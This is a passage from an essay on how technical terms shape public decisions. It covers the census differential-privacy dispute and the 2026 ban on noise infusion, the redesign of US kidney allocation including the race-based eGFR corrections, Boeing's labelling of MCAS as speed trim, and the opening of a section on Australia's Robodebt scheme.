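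People criticized the bureau's choice of epsilon, 19.61, from both sides. An expert witness for Alabama, which sued the bureau over the method, told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy would think so high an epsilon pointless, while many data users still complained of too much noise. Judson and Feigenbaum observe that a non-technical audience can easily follow the trade-off between accuracy and privacy, but not the meaning of 19.61. A mayor who wants to know how far off the town's population count could be cannot find out from epsilon alone, nor can a resident who wants to know whether a stranger could work out their race.

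### The dispute through its participants' eyes

The bureau's scientists expected data users to welcome the new openness. danah boyd did four years of fieldwork among people involved with the census, including 47 interviews about this dispute, and Jayshree Sarathy worked on an open-source differential privacy project. They sent drafts to 54 people with different positions to check that they had described everyone's views fairly, and attributed a view to a group only if they had at least three examples of it. Their study is good evidence of what people believed, but not of how common each belief was.

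Many of the people they met could hardly believe that the Census Bureau intended to alter its data, and seemed not to know that it had been doing so since 1990. In 2018 the bureau asked data users which statistics they needed, and they said they needed all of them. The bureau published its code, but most users wanted sample data they could compare with figures they already knew.

The sample data caused a further misunderstanding. The bureau ran its new method on the confidential 2010 records, but outsiders could compare the results only with the published 2010 figures, which the bureau had already altered by swapping. When officials pointed this out, some users felt cheated, because the bureau was justifying its new method by revealing errors in data it had long asked them to trust.

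A decision about format caused much of the trouble. Noise can turn a small count into a negative number, and the bureau's other software needed records of whole people, so a later step removed negative and fractional counts. If a block has no residents and the software adds the same noise as in Ana's block, the result is negative a third of the time. A simple correction changes negative results to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so the average empty block ends up with two-thirds of a resident. A thousand such blocks would gain about 667 imaginary people, and since the state's total has to stay the same, other places would lose the same number. The bureau's procedure was more elaborate, but early versions did inflate the population of small areas.

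Experts in differential privacy asked for the noisy counts from before this correction so they could check its effects. Some lawyers feared that a second set of figures would confuse the drawing of voting districts, and the bureau did not initially release them. Without the noisy counts, the experts most likely to defend the system wouldn't fully endorse it.

boyd and Sarathy conclude that the two sides disagreed about what a census is. Officials thought of every figure as an estimate with some error in it, while many users thought of the published figures as the facts. They call the shared picture of an objective, neutral count a "statistical imaginary", and argue that better communication alone won't restore trust once people stop believing in it. This is awkward for the argument against jargon. Much of the anger came after people had grasped the plain fact that the bureau changes its numbers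 on purpose.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *Comment*, rejected the suggestion that they had been misled by an illusion. They had studied how the new method would affect voting districts. Courts and map-makers use the published figures as they stand, so the effects of changing them are worth studying even if neither version is perfectly accurate. Swapping had also left block populations unchanged, so the published 2010 population totals matched the bureau's confidential ones. In the April 2021 test data, they found a pattern of more errors in racially diverse areas.

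Kenny and colleagues also questioned what the bureau meant by "privacy". North Carolina's public voter register lists race, so researchers can check guesses about it. Guesses based on surnames alone were wrong for 40.9% of voters. Adding census data protected at an epsilon of 19.61 reduced that to 15.5%. Researchers in differential privacy reply that this is statistical inference, not a breach. The guess would work about as well if the voter had never filled in the form, and their definition of privacy limits only what a person's own record adds. Kenny and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that the public understands privacy that way. "Privacy" is an ordinary word with a technical meaning here, like "risk" and "biased" in the tools that courts use.

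They add that a clash of outlooks can't explain the whole disagreement, since people can understand one another and still want different amounts of accuracy and privacy. I think the two papers are compatible on this point, because the confusion was real but people would have had a real dispute without it.

### The choices beneath the technical ones

In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024) studied the same events using public documents, without interviews. They used two tools from earlier research. The first is the handoff model, which one of the four authors, Deirdre Mulligan, developed with Helen Nissenbaum. It is a set of questions to ask when one part of a system replaces another: what the system does, what its parts are (including the people), which parts act on which others and how, and what prompted the change. For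 instance, when phones began to unlock by fingerprint or face, they still controlled access, but the roles of developers and users changed, as did the threats to privacy.

The second tool is the boundary object, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's term for something that different groups can work with together without agreeing about it. The bureau's test data could have been one. A computer scientist might use the data to check an algorithm, and a city planner might use the same data to see how the city's figures would change.

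Asking the handoff questions revealed several decisions about values in what was, on paper, the replacement of one way of protecting confidentiality with another. One was how to define confidentiality. The new method guards against the worst case, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, and gives the bureau a defence if someone blames it for a future leak. The bureau regarded this definition as its reading of the law, and outsiders had no say in it.

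The bureau also had to decide which counts to publish exactly. In 2010 it had left several counts unaltered for every one of more than 11 million blocks, including total population. For 2020 it altered the population count of every area smaller than a state. The bureau had a technical reason to keep the list of exact counts short: a count without noise uses an unlimited amount of epsilon. But it couldn't use mathematics to decide whose counts deserved to be on the list. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, asked the bureau to keep state-level figures for tribal areas exact, and the bureau refused.

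The bureau also had to decide what makes data useful. People who use census data for public health, education or anti-discrimination work have different ideas of when it is good enough. The new framework mostly reduced these ideas to accuracy, which is easier to measure.

Abdu and colleagues argue that the focus on epsilon narrowed the debate. It presented the dispute as a trade-off between two quantities, with a best answer somewhere along the scale, and drew attention away from the other decisions. On this account, a technical term can hide other value judgements even when people openly debate it, because they debate only the one judgement it names.

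The study also has the most direct evidence about vocabulary in this case. In July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians asked the bureau to avoid jargon when consulting tribal leaders. The organization wrote that earlier sessions had been "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience" and so were not meaningful consultation. These leaders were policymakers in their own right, and technical language had kept them from taking part. Computer scientists, however, needed technical language to give useful comments.

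The bureau had produced webinars, handbooks, videos, interactive notebooks and six sets of test data. Abdu and colleagues think these failed to bridge the gap partly because too few communities had a trusted expert of their own to explain the materials. But jargon doesn't account for the refusal over tribal counts. The Congress had found the choice that mattered to it and asked for a specific change, which the bureau had the authority to refuse.

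### What swapping had hidden

A defender of technical terms can draw the opposite lesson from these events. "Swapping" is a plain word, and the bureau's published documentation described the method in fairly plain English. Yet for three censuses hardly anyone outside the bureau discussed how much it reduced accuracy, and they couldn't have done so in any detail because the rate was secret. *The Balancing Act of Producing Accurate and Confidential Statistics* (Census Bureau, 2018) made this point in favour of the change: "By design, traditional techniques could not reveal the level of noise applied."

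With differential privacy, the bureau could publish its code and settings without helping an attacker. People argued about epsilon, the privacy parameter, and the bureau raised it from 4.5 to 19.61 in about 20 months. It also changed how it handled tribal areas and small towns. Abdu and colleagues accept that the formal approach let people reason about policy decisions that had previously been hidden. Kenny and colleagues, among the method's best-known critics, call the rounds of feedback and revision exemplary.

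I find this partly persuasive, because the obscure term revealed a choice that the familiar one had concealed. But the bureau also disclosed more than it had before, and that probably did more to expose the choice than the change in vocabulary. If the bureau had published the swapping rate in 1990, people could have argued about that. The benefits also went mainly to people who could analyse the test data, and the tribal leaders' letter shows how much harder it was for others.

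### The order of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, ended this approach with order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order covers statistics from the bureau and from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It defines noise infusion as changing a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries" and states, "Any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies."

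The agencies must now prefer coarsening, which means "reducing the level of detail or specificity of published statistics", for example by rounding or combining areas. They may withhold figures only as a last resort.

The definition left unclear whether the order bans swapping. Swapping moves real records around and doesn't literally add random values, so it might be legal. In July, PRB (2026), a population research organisation, was still asking whether it counted as noise infusion. In 2021, the bureau itself had described swapping as a way of injecting statistical noise. Depending on how officials interpret "noise infusion", the order either returns the census to its methods of 1990 to 2010 or bans those as well.

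The published order gave no reason for the change, though it named "accurate and objective information" as the department's primary aim (Carolina Demography, 2026). The department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics. NPR asked for examples but got no answer (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, NPR story on Michigan Public). According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

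That is a reasonable thing to want from official statistics. Anyone can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, but a reader of the 2020 census who saw an odd figure for a small town couldn't tell whether it was true. One commenter on a blog post about the order cited Kiryas Joel, a largely Hasidic town in New York, where the census reported 17 Native Americans. That count might be accurate, or the software might have produced it.

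The blog post was by Cynthia Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, with Abowd, Sarathy and four others as co-signatories. Dwork is one of the inventors of differential privacy and Abowd brought it to the census, so they have an interest in the method, but their main technical argument is easy to check. They imagine a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing any company's number of employees would break the law, so the bureau publishes only combined figures. With invented numbers, these could be:

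- 17 employees at the two companies in North Bend
- 28 at the two companies in South Bend
- 32 at the two breweries
- 20 at the two publicly owned companies, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler

Adding the last two figures and subtracting the South Bend total gives 24, which is twice the number of employees at North Bend's brewery. The brewery therefore has 12 employees, and subtraction gives the counts for the other three companies. Although each published figure was coarse, together they reveal the exact count for all four companies. Noise would make the sums inexact, so the calculation would no longer give certain answers.

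Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues similarly that banning noise doesn't remove the trade-off, because the bureau then has to publish less or protect people less. APDU, an association of people who use public data, reports in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that even critics of the 2020 method are deeply concerned about the order. It expects rural places to suffer most; Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), also warns of losses in race and ethnicity figures. Abowd told NPR that the 2030 data for drawing voting districts would need a complete redesign, and that most map-makers would probably find coarsened data unusable.

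Accounts differ on what officials said when they answered questions at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relied on notes by audience members, reported that the bureau would stop publishing entire data sets and that officials denied any political aim. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, wrote that the bureau's leaders had said no data products would end. Both accounts could be nearly right if the bureau keeps a product but drops many of its tables. One official said that small populations had always been "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance", which is a fair criticism of the old methods too.

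The first clear effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, the bureau's large annual survey of households. On August 4 the bureau postponed the survey's one-year results without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, told the commerce secretary that this was a direct result of the order. The Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled the results for areas with at least 65,000 people for October 29, along with a smaller set for areas with at least 20,000. On December 4 the bureau said it was working towards a January 2027 release of the five-year results, which smaller places depend on.

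The order is also one of several proposed changes. In *Counted*, which introduced a Harvard panel on preserving census data and access to them, Hardy (2026) listed a citizenship question and a rollback of the standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity among the plans under government review for 2030. The panelists included boyd, whose book about the bureau's civil servants, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, had just come out.

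### Did the word "noise" matter?

In everyday English, noise is interference to be removed from a signal, so a policymaker who hears that a statistical agency adds noise to its figures could easily conclude that the agency is spoiling them. "Rounding" sounds harmless by comparison, though it also replaces true numbers with false ones. Rounding counts to the nearest ten changes them by 2.5 on average, while the noise in Ana's block changes them by about 1.3. The two methods don't give the same protection, however, and rounding has the advantage of a known maximum error. APDU notes that, in general, modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

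It is plausible that the word "noise" made the ban easier to propose and defend, but none of the sources on the order shows that it influenced the people who wrote it. Eichamer's statement is consistent with this interpretation, but also with a considered objection to publishing altered figures. Another commenter on Dwork's post thought "noise infusion" sounded like a too-clever solution that ordinary people would reject. That commenter correctly understood that the method changes the data before they are shared, and still disliked it.

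Dwork and the co-signatories argue instead that the order serves political interests. They quote a complaint from a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status from the census. If they are right, the people behind the order understood the method well, and a friendlier name would not have prevented the ban. The bureau's officials deny a political motive, and the order doesn't mention citizenship.

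Whatever the motive, this time a policymaker recognised a technical method as a matter of policy and took the decision away from the experts. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no position on the order, describes the whole debate as centred on the difference between policy and statistics. But the order settles only which tools the bureau may use, not how much privacy people should have. Somebody still has to decide how many people a place needs before the bureau publishes its poverty rate, or how wide an age band should be. The order sets no figures for these decisions, and it assigns the legal review of each product to the directors of the two agencies and the department's lawyers.

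## Kidney allocation: a technical system whose values were argued in public

In the census dispute, most people could not tell what a given epsilon would do to their own town. The effects were clearer to patients who argued over the American system for allocating donated kidneys, because analysts showed them a bar chart of the share of kidneys each age group would get under the old and proposed rules.

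David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) is the main history of that argument. It uses interviews, unpublished archives and published documents to trace the system's redesign between 2004 and 2014. Robinson trained in law and co-founded Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology.

### Who ranks the patients

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ at any time, most of them for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a regional organisation enters its details into a national computer system, which lists possible recipients in order of priority. The first patient's transplant team quickly accepts the kidney or declines it, in which case the offer moves down the list. The order depends on blood type, location and immune compatibility as well as time spent waiting.

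Congress set up the allocation system in 1984 with a law that called for computer matching by "established medical criteria". The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and a non-profit called UNOS runs the software. Robinson described the safeguards in a talk at Data & Society, a research institute. OPTN publishes its proposals and invites comments, and its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for patients, donors and their families. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, audits the results and simulates proposed changes.

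Medical criteria alone can't determine who should get a kidney, because far more people could benefit from each one than can receive it. For years the rules gave heavy priority to patients whose tissue proteins matched the donor's. This tended to disadvantage Black patients, because those proteins correlate with race and Black Americans have about three times the white rate of kidney failure, while the racial makeup of donors is similar to that of the general population. Robinson thinks some doctors gave matching more clinical weight than the evidence supported because doing so let them avoid an openly ethical decision. OPTN gradually reduced the priority given to matching, and many of the physicians who pressed for this change were African American.

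### Life years from transplant

By 2003 the system ranked people mainly by waiting time. A kidney from a young donor might go to someone with few years left, while a young patient might get an old kidney and later need another. OPTN's board ordered a full review, and in 2004 it told the reviewers to consider how much life each transplant would add.

The resulting measure was life years from transplant, or LYFT. It is the time a patient could expect to live with a particular kidney, minus the time they could expect to live on dialysis (treatment by a machine that cleans the blood). To use invented figures, a 25-year-old who would live 35 years with the kidney and 15 without it gains 20 years. A 60-year-old who would live 14 years with it and six without it gains eight, so ranking by LYFT puts the 25-year-old first.

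Many doctors liked this because it values a year of life equally, no matter whose it is. But young people usually have more years to gain. At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, the registry's analysts showed that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half, as Robinson recounted in a panel discussion published by Hendrix (2023), in *Voices in the Code*.

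One speaker, Clive Grawe, was a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease. He had run marathons and followed his doctors' advice for decades, and his kidneys had lasted. Under LYFT, he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if they had failed when he was young. Other critics noted that LYFT would also tend to favor richer and whiter patients, who are healthier on average and so get more years out of a kidney.

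Accounts of why LYFT failed differ. Robinson attributes its rejection largely to objections like Grawe's. In OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, published for comment in September 2012, the kidney committee instead cited complexity. It said that LYFT used too many variables, and that a patient's priority could change so much from one offer to the next that hospitals would struggle to keep the right people ready for surgery. The committee's timeline also shows that OPTN kept considering LYFT after the Dallas meeting, circulating it again in September 2008 and holding another forum in January 2009. Both the objections and the complexity may have contributed. But someone who read only the committee's explanation could mistake a dispute about fairness to older patients for a practical problem with hospital schedules.

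The committee's second proposal, released in 2011, was to keep everyone's chance of a transplant roughly the same and change only who got which kidney. The best fifth of kidneys would go first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival. For the other kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. Objectors said this broke the Age Discrimination Act, and after consulting lawyers the committee dropped the age bands.

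### The compromise and its two scores

The system that began on December 4, 2014 kept the matching for the best fifth of kidneys and went back to allocating most of the others by waiting time. It uses two scores.

*Estimated post-transplant survival* (EPTS) uses a patient's age, diabetes status, years on dialysis and any earlier transplant. For someone over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the 2012 formula reduces to

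EPTS = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Diabetes adds 1.262 and shrinks the two multipliers to 0.032 and 0.216. A lower score means longer expected survival.

The *kidney donor profile index* (KDPI) combines ten facts about the donor, such as age, weight and cause of death, and compares the result with the previous year's donors. A KDPI of 90% means the kidney has a higher estimated risk of failure than the kidneys of 90% of those donors, so a lower figure is better here too.

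Three hypothetical patients live in the same area, and all have the right blood type and no special priority. Only one of them, Dana, is among the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival.

| | Dana | Victor | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 55 | 35 |
| Diabetes | No | No | Yes |
| Years on dialysis, and so points | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| EPTS score | 0.82 | 2.02 | 1.88 |
| Place for a kidney with a KDPI of 15% | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
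| Place for a kidney with a KDPI of 50% | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The first kidney is among the best 20%, so Dana gets the offer even though she has waited the shortest time. (Children, people who have donated an organ themselves, and people whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney would come before her.) The second kidney is allocated by points, with one point for each year of waiting, so Victor is first.

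Without diabetes, Rosa would have scored 0.91, close to Dana's score. With it, she scores about the same as a 56-year-old without diabetes who has spent as long on dialysis. Robinson points out in Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* that diabetes is concentrated among people who have had worse access to medical care. So for a fifth of the kidneys, the compromise still puts them at a disadvantage because of that history. It also kept age as the main factor in a score, after lawyers had warned against using explicit age bands.

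The committee openly acknowledged that EPTS was a weak predictor. Given two patients, the score correctly predicts which one will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and adding all other available data would raise that only to about 71%. The committee therefore used EPTS to sort patients into two broad groups rather than rank them individually.

The committee's headline forecast was that the new rules would achieve "an additional 8,380 life years" annually. It multiplied the number of recipients by their median survival after transplant, which rose in the simulations from 11.82 to 12.73 years. Part of that increase comes from choosing people who would have lived longer anyway. The same document also gives the median gain compared with staying on the waiting list, which rose only from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Multiplying that by the number of recipients gives about 2,100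 extra years. Both calculations are legitimate, but a patient who heard "an additional 8,380 life years" would probably think it meant years gained compared with staying on the waiting list, which the 8,380 figure doesn't measure.

Another change in 2014, which drew less argument, was to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients listed years later. Waiting time had previously started when a hospital put a patient on the list, which favoured people with good doctors. Robinson's charts show that the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed after the new rules took effect.

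### Why people could see the choice

"Life years from transplant" is a technical term, and its calculation was hard to follow. Grawe could still dispute it because the registry had calculated and graphed its effect on people his age. Robinson says he used to believe that publishing the data would be enough to involve the public. He now thinks somebody has to be paid to write the summaries and draw the graphs. It also helped that everyone argued from the same analysis, produced by a body that did not run the software.

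Some of the professionals were unusually willing to call a technical question a moral one, even one that looked as technical as how to round a score. In Marketplace's *Who gets a kidney transplant?* (2022), Robinson describes a call from data scientists at UNOS who could calculate a patient's score to 15 decimal places and wanted to know how many to use. Robinson suggested using them all, for precision. They replied that such a small difference in scores doesn't reflect any medical difference between patients, so using it to decide who gets the organ would only be pretending that medicine had settled the matter.

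This habit is older than the software. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among them. The public was appalled when it learned of this, partly because the committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men who supported families. Robinson still admires the committee's honesty about who was choosing. He calls numbers a "moral anesthetic" because saying that Alice has more points than Bob makes it easier to forget that Bob doesn't get a kidney. He also thinks people who must make such choices every day may need some anaesthetic.

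Robinson found that years of meetings changed what people, including patients, thought was fair. By the end, many accepted a compromise they had helped to make, although some were just worn down. Face-to-face contact probably helped. People on dialysis spend about 12 hours a week among medical staff, and one activist turned out to be a patient of a doctor involved in the policy.

Those conditions are hard to copy. Organs also can't be sold, so the system depends on donors' trust, which gives officials a strong reason to be open. Robinson's students brought him the case because they were looking for software that people had governed relatively well. The case is good evidence that laypeople can change the values in a complicated system, but it doesn't show how often open meetings achieve this, or whether the chart would have been enough without the patients on the board. Nobody compared the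 results with those from a similar group that received LYFT only as a formula.

### What it cost, and who was missing

The redesign took more than ten years, and in that time OPTN kept allocating kidneys under rules it already considered wasteful. Taking part was also hard for patients. Robinson argues that a patient who can get to a meeting on a Tuesday evening probably has good access to care, and he doesn't think the transplant community did much to help the others attend. Plain-language summaries also gave power to the experts who wrote them, since they chose what to include.

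The debate left out some large inequalities. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local zone, and median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. The registry's analysis had found that a patient's zone affected their chance of a transplant more than any other factor that was supposed to be irrelevant. Yet Robinson found hardly any discussion of geography in thousands of pages of records. The information was available, but nobody had the political will to reopen the question.

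In November 2017, a lawsuit challenged the zones used to allocate lungs. Miriam Holman, who was in New York and urgently needed a lung, objected that one from nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there. Within days, OPTN had to abandon the zones for lungs. The change took longer for kidneys, but OPTN (2019) proposed removing the zones from the kidney rules too, because federal regulations generally forbid allocation based on where patients live.

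The rules also apply only to patients a hospital has put on the waiting list. Regulators grade hospitals on their transplant results, which gives surgeons a reason to refuse a patient who lives alone or might miss check-ups. One surgeon told a meeting that Robinson attended, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world."

### The race adjustment

An adult on the list can begin earning waiting time before starting dialysis if their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, is 20 or lower. Healthy adults under 60 score above 90. Doctors usually calculate the estimate from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product.

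In 1999 researchers added an adjustment to a common version of the equation that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. The adjustment rested on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose estimate is 22 with the adjustment and 19 without it. Only the lower estimate lets the patient start accruing waiting time for a transplant, so under the adjustment the patient has to get sicker first.

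OPTN barred such equations from July 27, 2022, more than seven years after the new system began. It then planned to make correcting the records of patients already on the list voluntary, because it expected hospitals to object to the work. Public comments overwhelmingly favoured compulsory corrections, and the committees changed the plan. From January 5, 2023, hospitals had a year to search their lists, notify patients and request the missing time.

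Openness also made it slower to add requirements. Some committee members wanted each hospital to submit a full list of its Black patients, showing whom it considered eligible. Collecting this new data would have required another round of public comment and caused more delay, so the committees settled for a signed statement that the work was done.

The first official figures were small. UNOS reported that 506 patients with corrected waiting times received kidneys in the first six months. By June 2025 the totals in the national transplant data were much larger, as the Inquirer's report on a study led by Rohan Khazanchi shows:

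- More than 21,000 Black patients had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years.
- Of these, 7,484 had received a kidney.
- Fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a correction.

These counts of corrections leave out anyone who died before the change or never got a doctor's referral, and the number of people harmed is unknown. Khazanchi suggests that some patients without a correction had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals had fewer resources for finding old test results.

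The corrections seem to have helped. Khazanchi's team found an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients, which then levelled off, and no significant change for others. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Their chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, although it also rose for most other groups. Because the ban and the corrections overlapped, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

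Secrecy does not easily explain this failure, since the adjustment was part of a published equation that doctors used every day. The 2012 proposal also included a separate race term in its table for kidney quality. This term made the estimated risk of failure about 20% higher for an African American donor's kidney than for an otherwise identical one, the same penalty as about 14 extra years of donor age. People who spent a decade debating fairness between young and old had access to these figures, but the figures looked like medical measurements. Robinson concludes more generally that an algorithm directs moral attention to the settings people are already adjusting, much as epsilon did in the census.

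### The rules in 2026

OPTN is still working on a replacement called continuous distribution. Instead of the present categories, it would use a single score that combines all of a patient's characteristics with some of the donor's (OPTN, 2025). A patient just outside the top 20% would no longer drop behind everyone inside it. In its update *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports that the kidney committee was still discussing how to avoid wasting kidneys and how to place those that hospitals are reluctant to accept. There is no sign that OPTN had adopted the new system by December 2026.

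Committee members now have better tools for seeing what a setting does. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that models a year of transplants in about 15 seconds, down from over six hours. It also describes a website where members can explore the results of thousands of possible policies. Members still have to decide how much weight to give a year of waiting relative to a year of expected survival.

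The race corrections are unfinished too. Hospitals must check every newly listed patient, and *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed requiring them to tell each patient whether the hospital found the old test results and requested a correction. The rules at the time required hospitals to tell patients that corrections existed, but not whether they would get one.

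## Official inquiries: aircraft software, welfare debts and exam grades

Most of the evidence on the census and on kidneys comes from material that officials published or that participants were willing to share. After a public failure, investigators can often obtain emails, minutes and drafts not meant for outsiders. These can help show whether somebody picked a word to hide a decision or just didn't think about it.

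Deliberate concealment occurs when a writer knows that a fact matters to the reader and words the document so that the reader will miss it. Careless wording is more innocent, because the writer uses a habitual term without considering how an outsider will understand it. A failure to ask occurs when a document contains enough to prompt a question, but the person in charge doesn't ask it. A rival explanation is that the decision-maker understood the choice and went ahead anyway, in which case clearer writing would have changed nothing.

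### Boeing: a new function under an old name

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of the internal records, drawing on about 600,000 pages of documents and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its conclusions are one party's, but it quotes the records at length and includes Boeing's replies.

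The MAX was an update of an older model with larger engines. The old plane sat too low for them to fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled when its wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Adding thrust at that angle pushed the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken, which the regulations don't allow.

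Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both flights that crashed, a faulty sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On the Indonesian flight, it did this more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring the nose back up.

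The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, decides how much extra training pilots need before they can switch to a new version of a plane. Its scale runs from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. On May 4, 2013, the chief project engineer listed this goal among the programme's open risks, citing, among other concerns, a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary.

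Later that month a group of employees discussed what to call the software. They wrote in Boeing's compliance database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. They recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an existing system that also moved the stabiliser.

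According to minutes that an employee emailed on June 7, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside the company but to describe the function externally as "an addition to Speed Trim". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

People rarely write down, as they did here, the effect they expect a technical label to have on a regulator. The example doesn't fit the usual complaint about jargon, because the unfamiliar acronym, MCAS, was likely to attract attention, while the familiar term, "speed trim", made the software look routine. The word "swapping" had a similar effect in the census. Describing MCAS as part of the speed trim system was technically accurate, but it left out how differently the two functions behaved. Indonesian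 investigators noted that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster, and that a crew who had never heard of it might mistake it for Speed Trim.

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020 that it had hidden nothing. It said its employees had, over many years, identified MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had expressly called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but objects to how Boeing presented that information.

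A review by several aviation authorities found that the details of MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The reviewers believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that examines one feature of a plane in depth. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

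On March 30, 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a much more powerful version of the MCAS software, which worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

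In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing never gave the FAA this result, and no rule specifically required it to.

The 2013 meeting is the best evidence of deliberate concealment, because the group chose the wording to avoid scrutiny and recorded that reason in the minutes. It doesn't prove a company-wide plan, since no senior executives attended and other employees kept telling regulators about MCAS. The committee says it is "difficult to know" whether Boeing meant to deceive or showed poor judgement in the later omissions from the manuals. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, testified that the company had wanted to give pilots only information useful to them. His explanation may have been sincere, but it differs from the reason in the minutes.

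Both the FAA and Boeing also failed to ask questions. The FAA had planned to retain approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both to Boeing in the last months before certification. It rejected a draft of the second analysis that needed corrections and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version. At Boeing, the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had the authority and technical training to find out, so specialised language is a poor excuse for his not knowing.

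The records don't show that the FAA weighed the risk the software posed if a sensor failed against the cost of training, and accepted that risk. Boeing says it told the FAA several times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the redesigned software working in test flights. This is some evidence that the regulator understood the risk and went ahead, but watching software work correctly doesn't necessarily reveal what it does when a sensor fails.

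A more honest label might not have prevented the crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" as one of five main factors in the committee's report, alongside production pressure, faulty design assumptions, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator.

### Robodebt: the sentence that never reached the cabinet

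Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on "income averaging". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that this method, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

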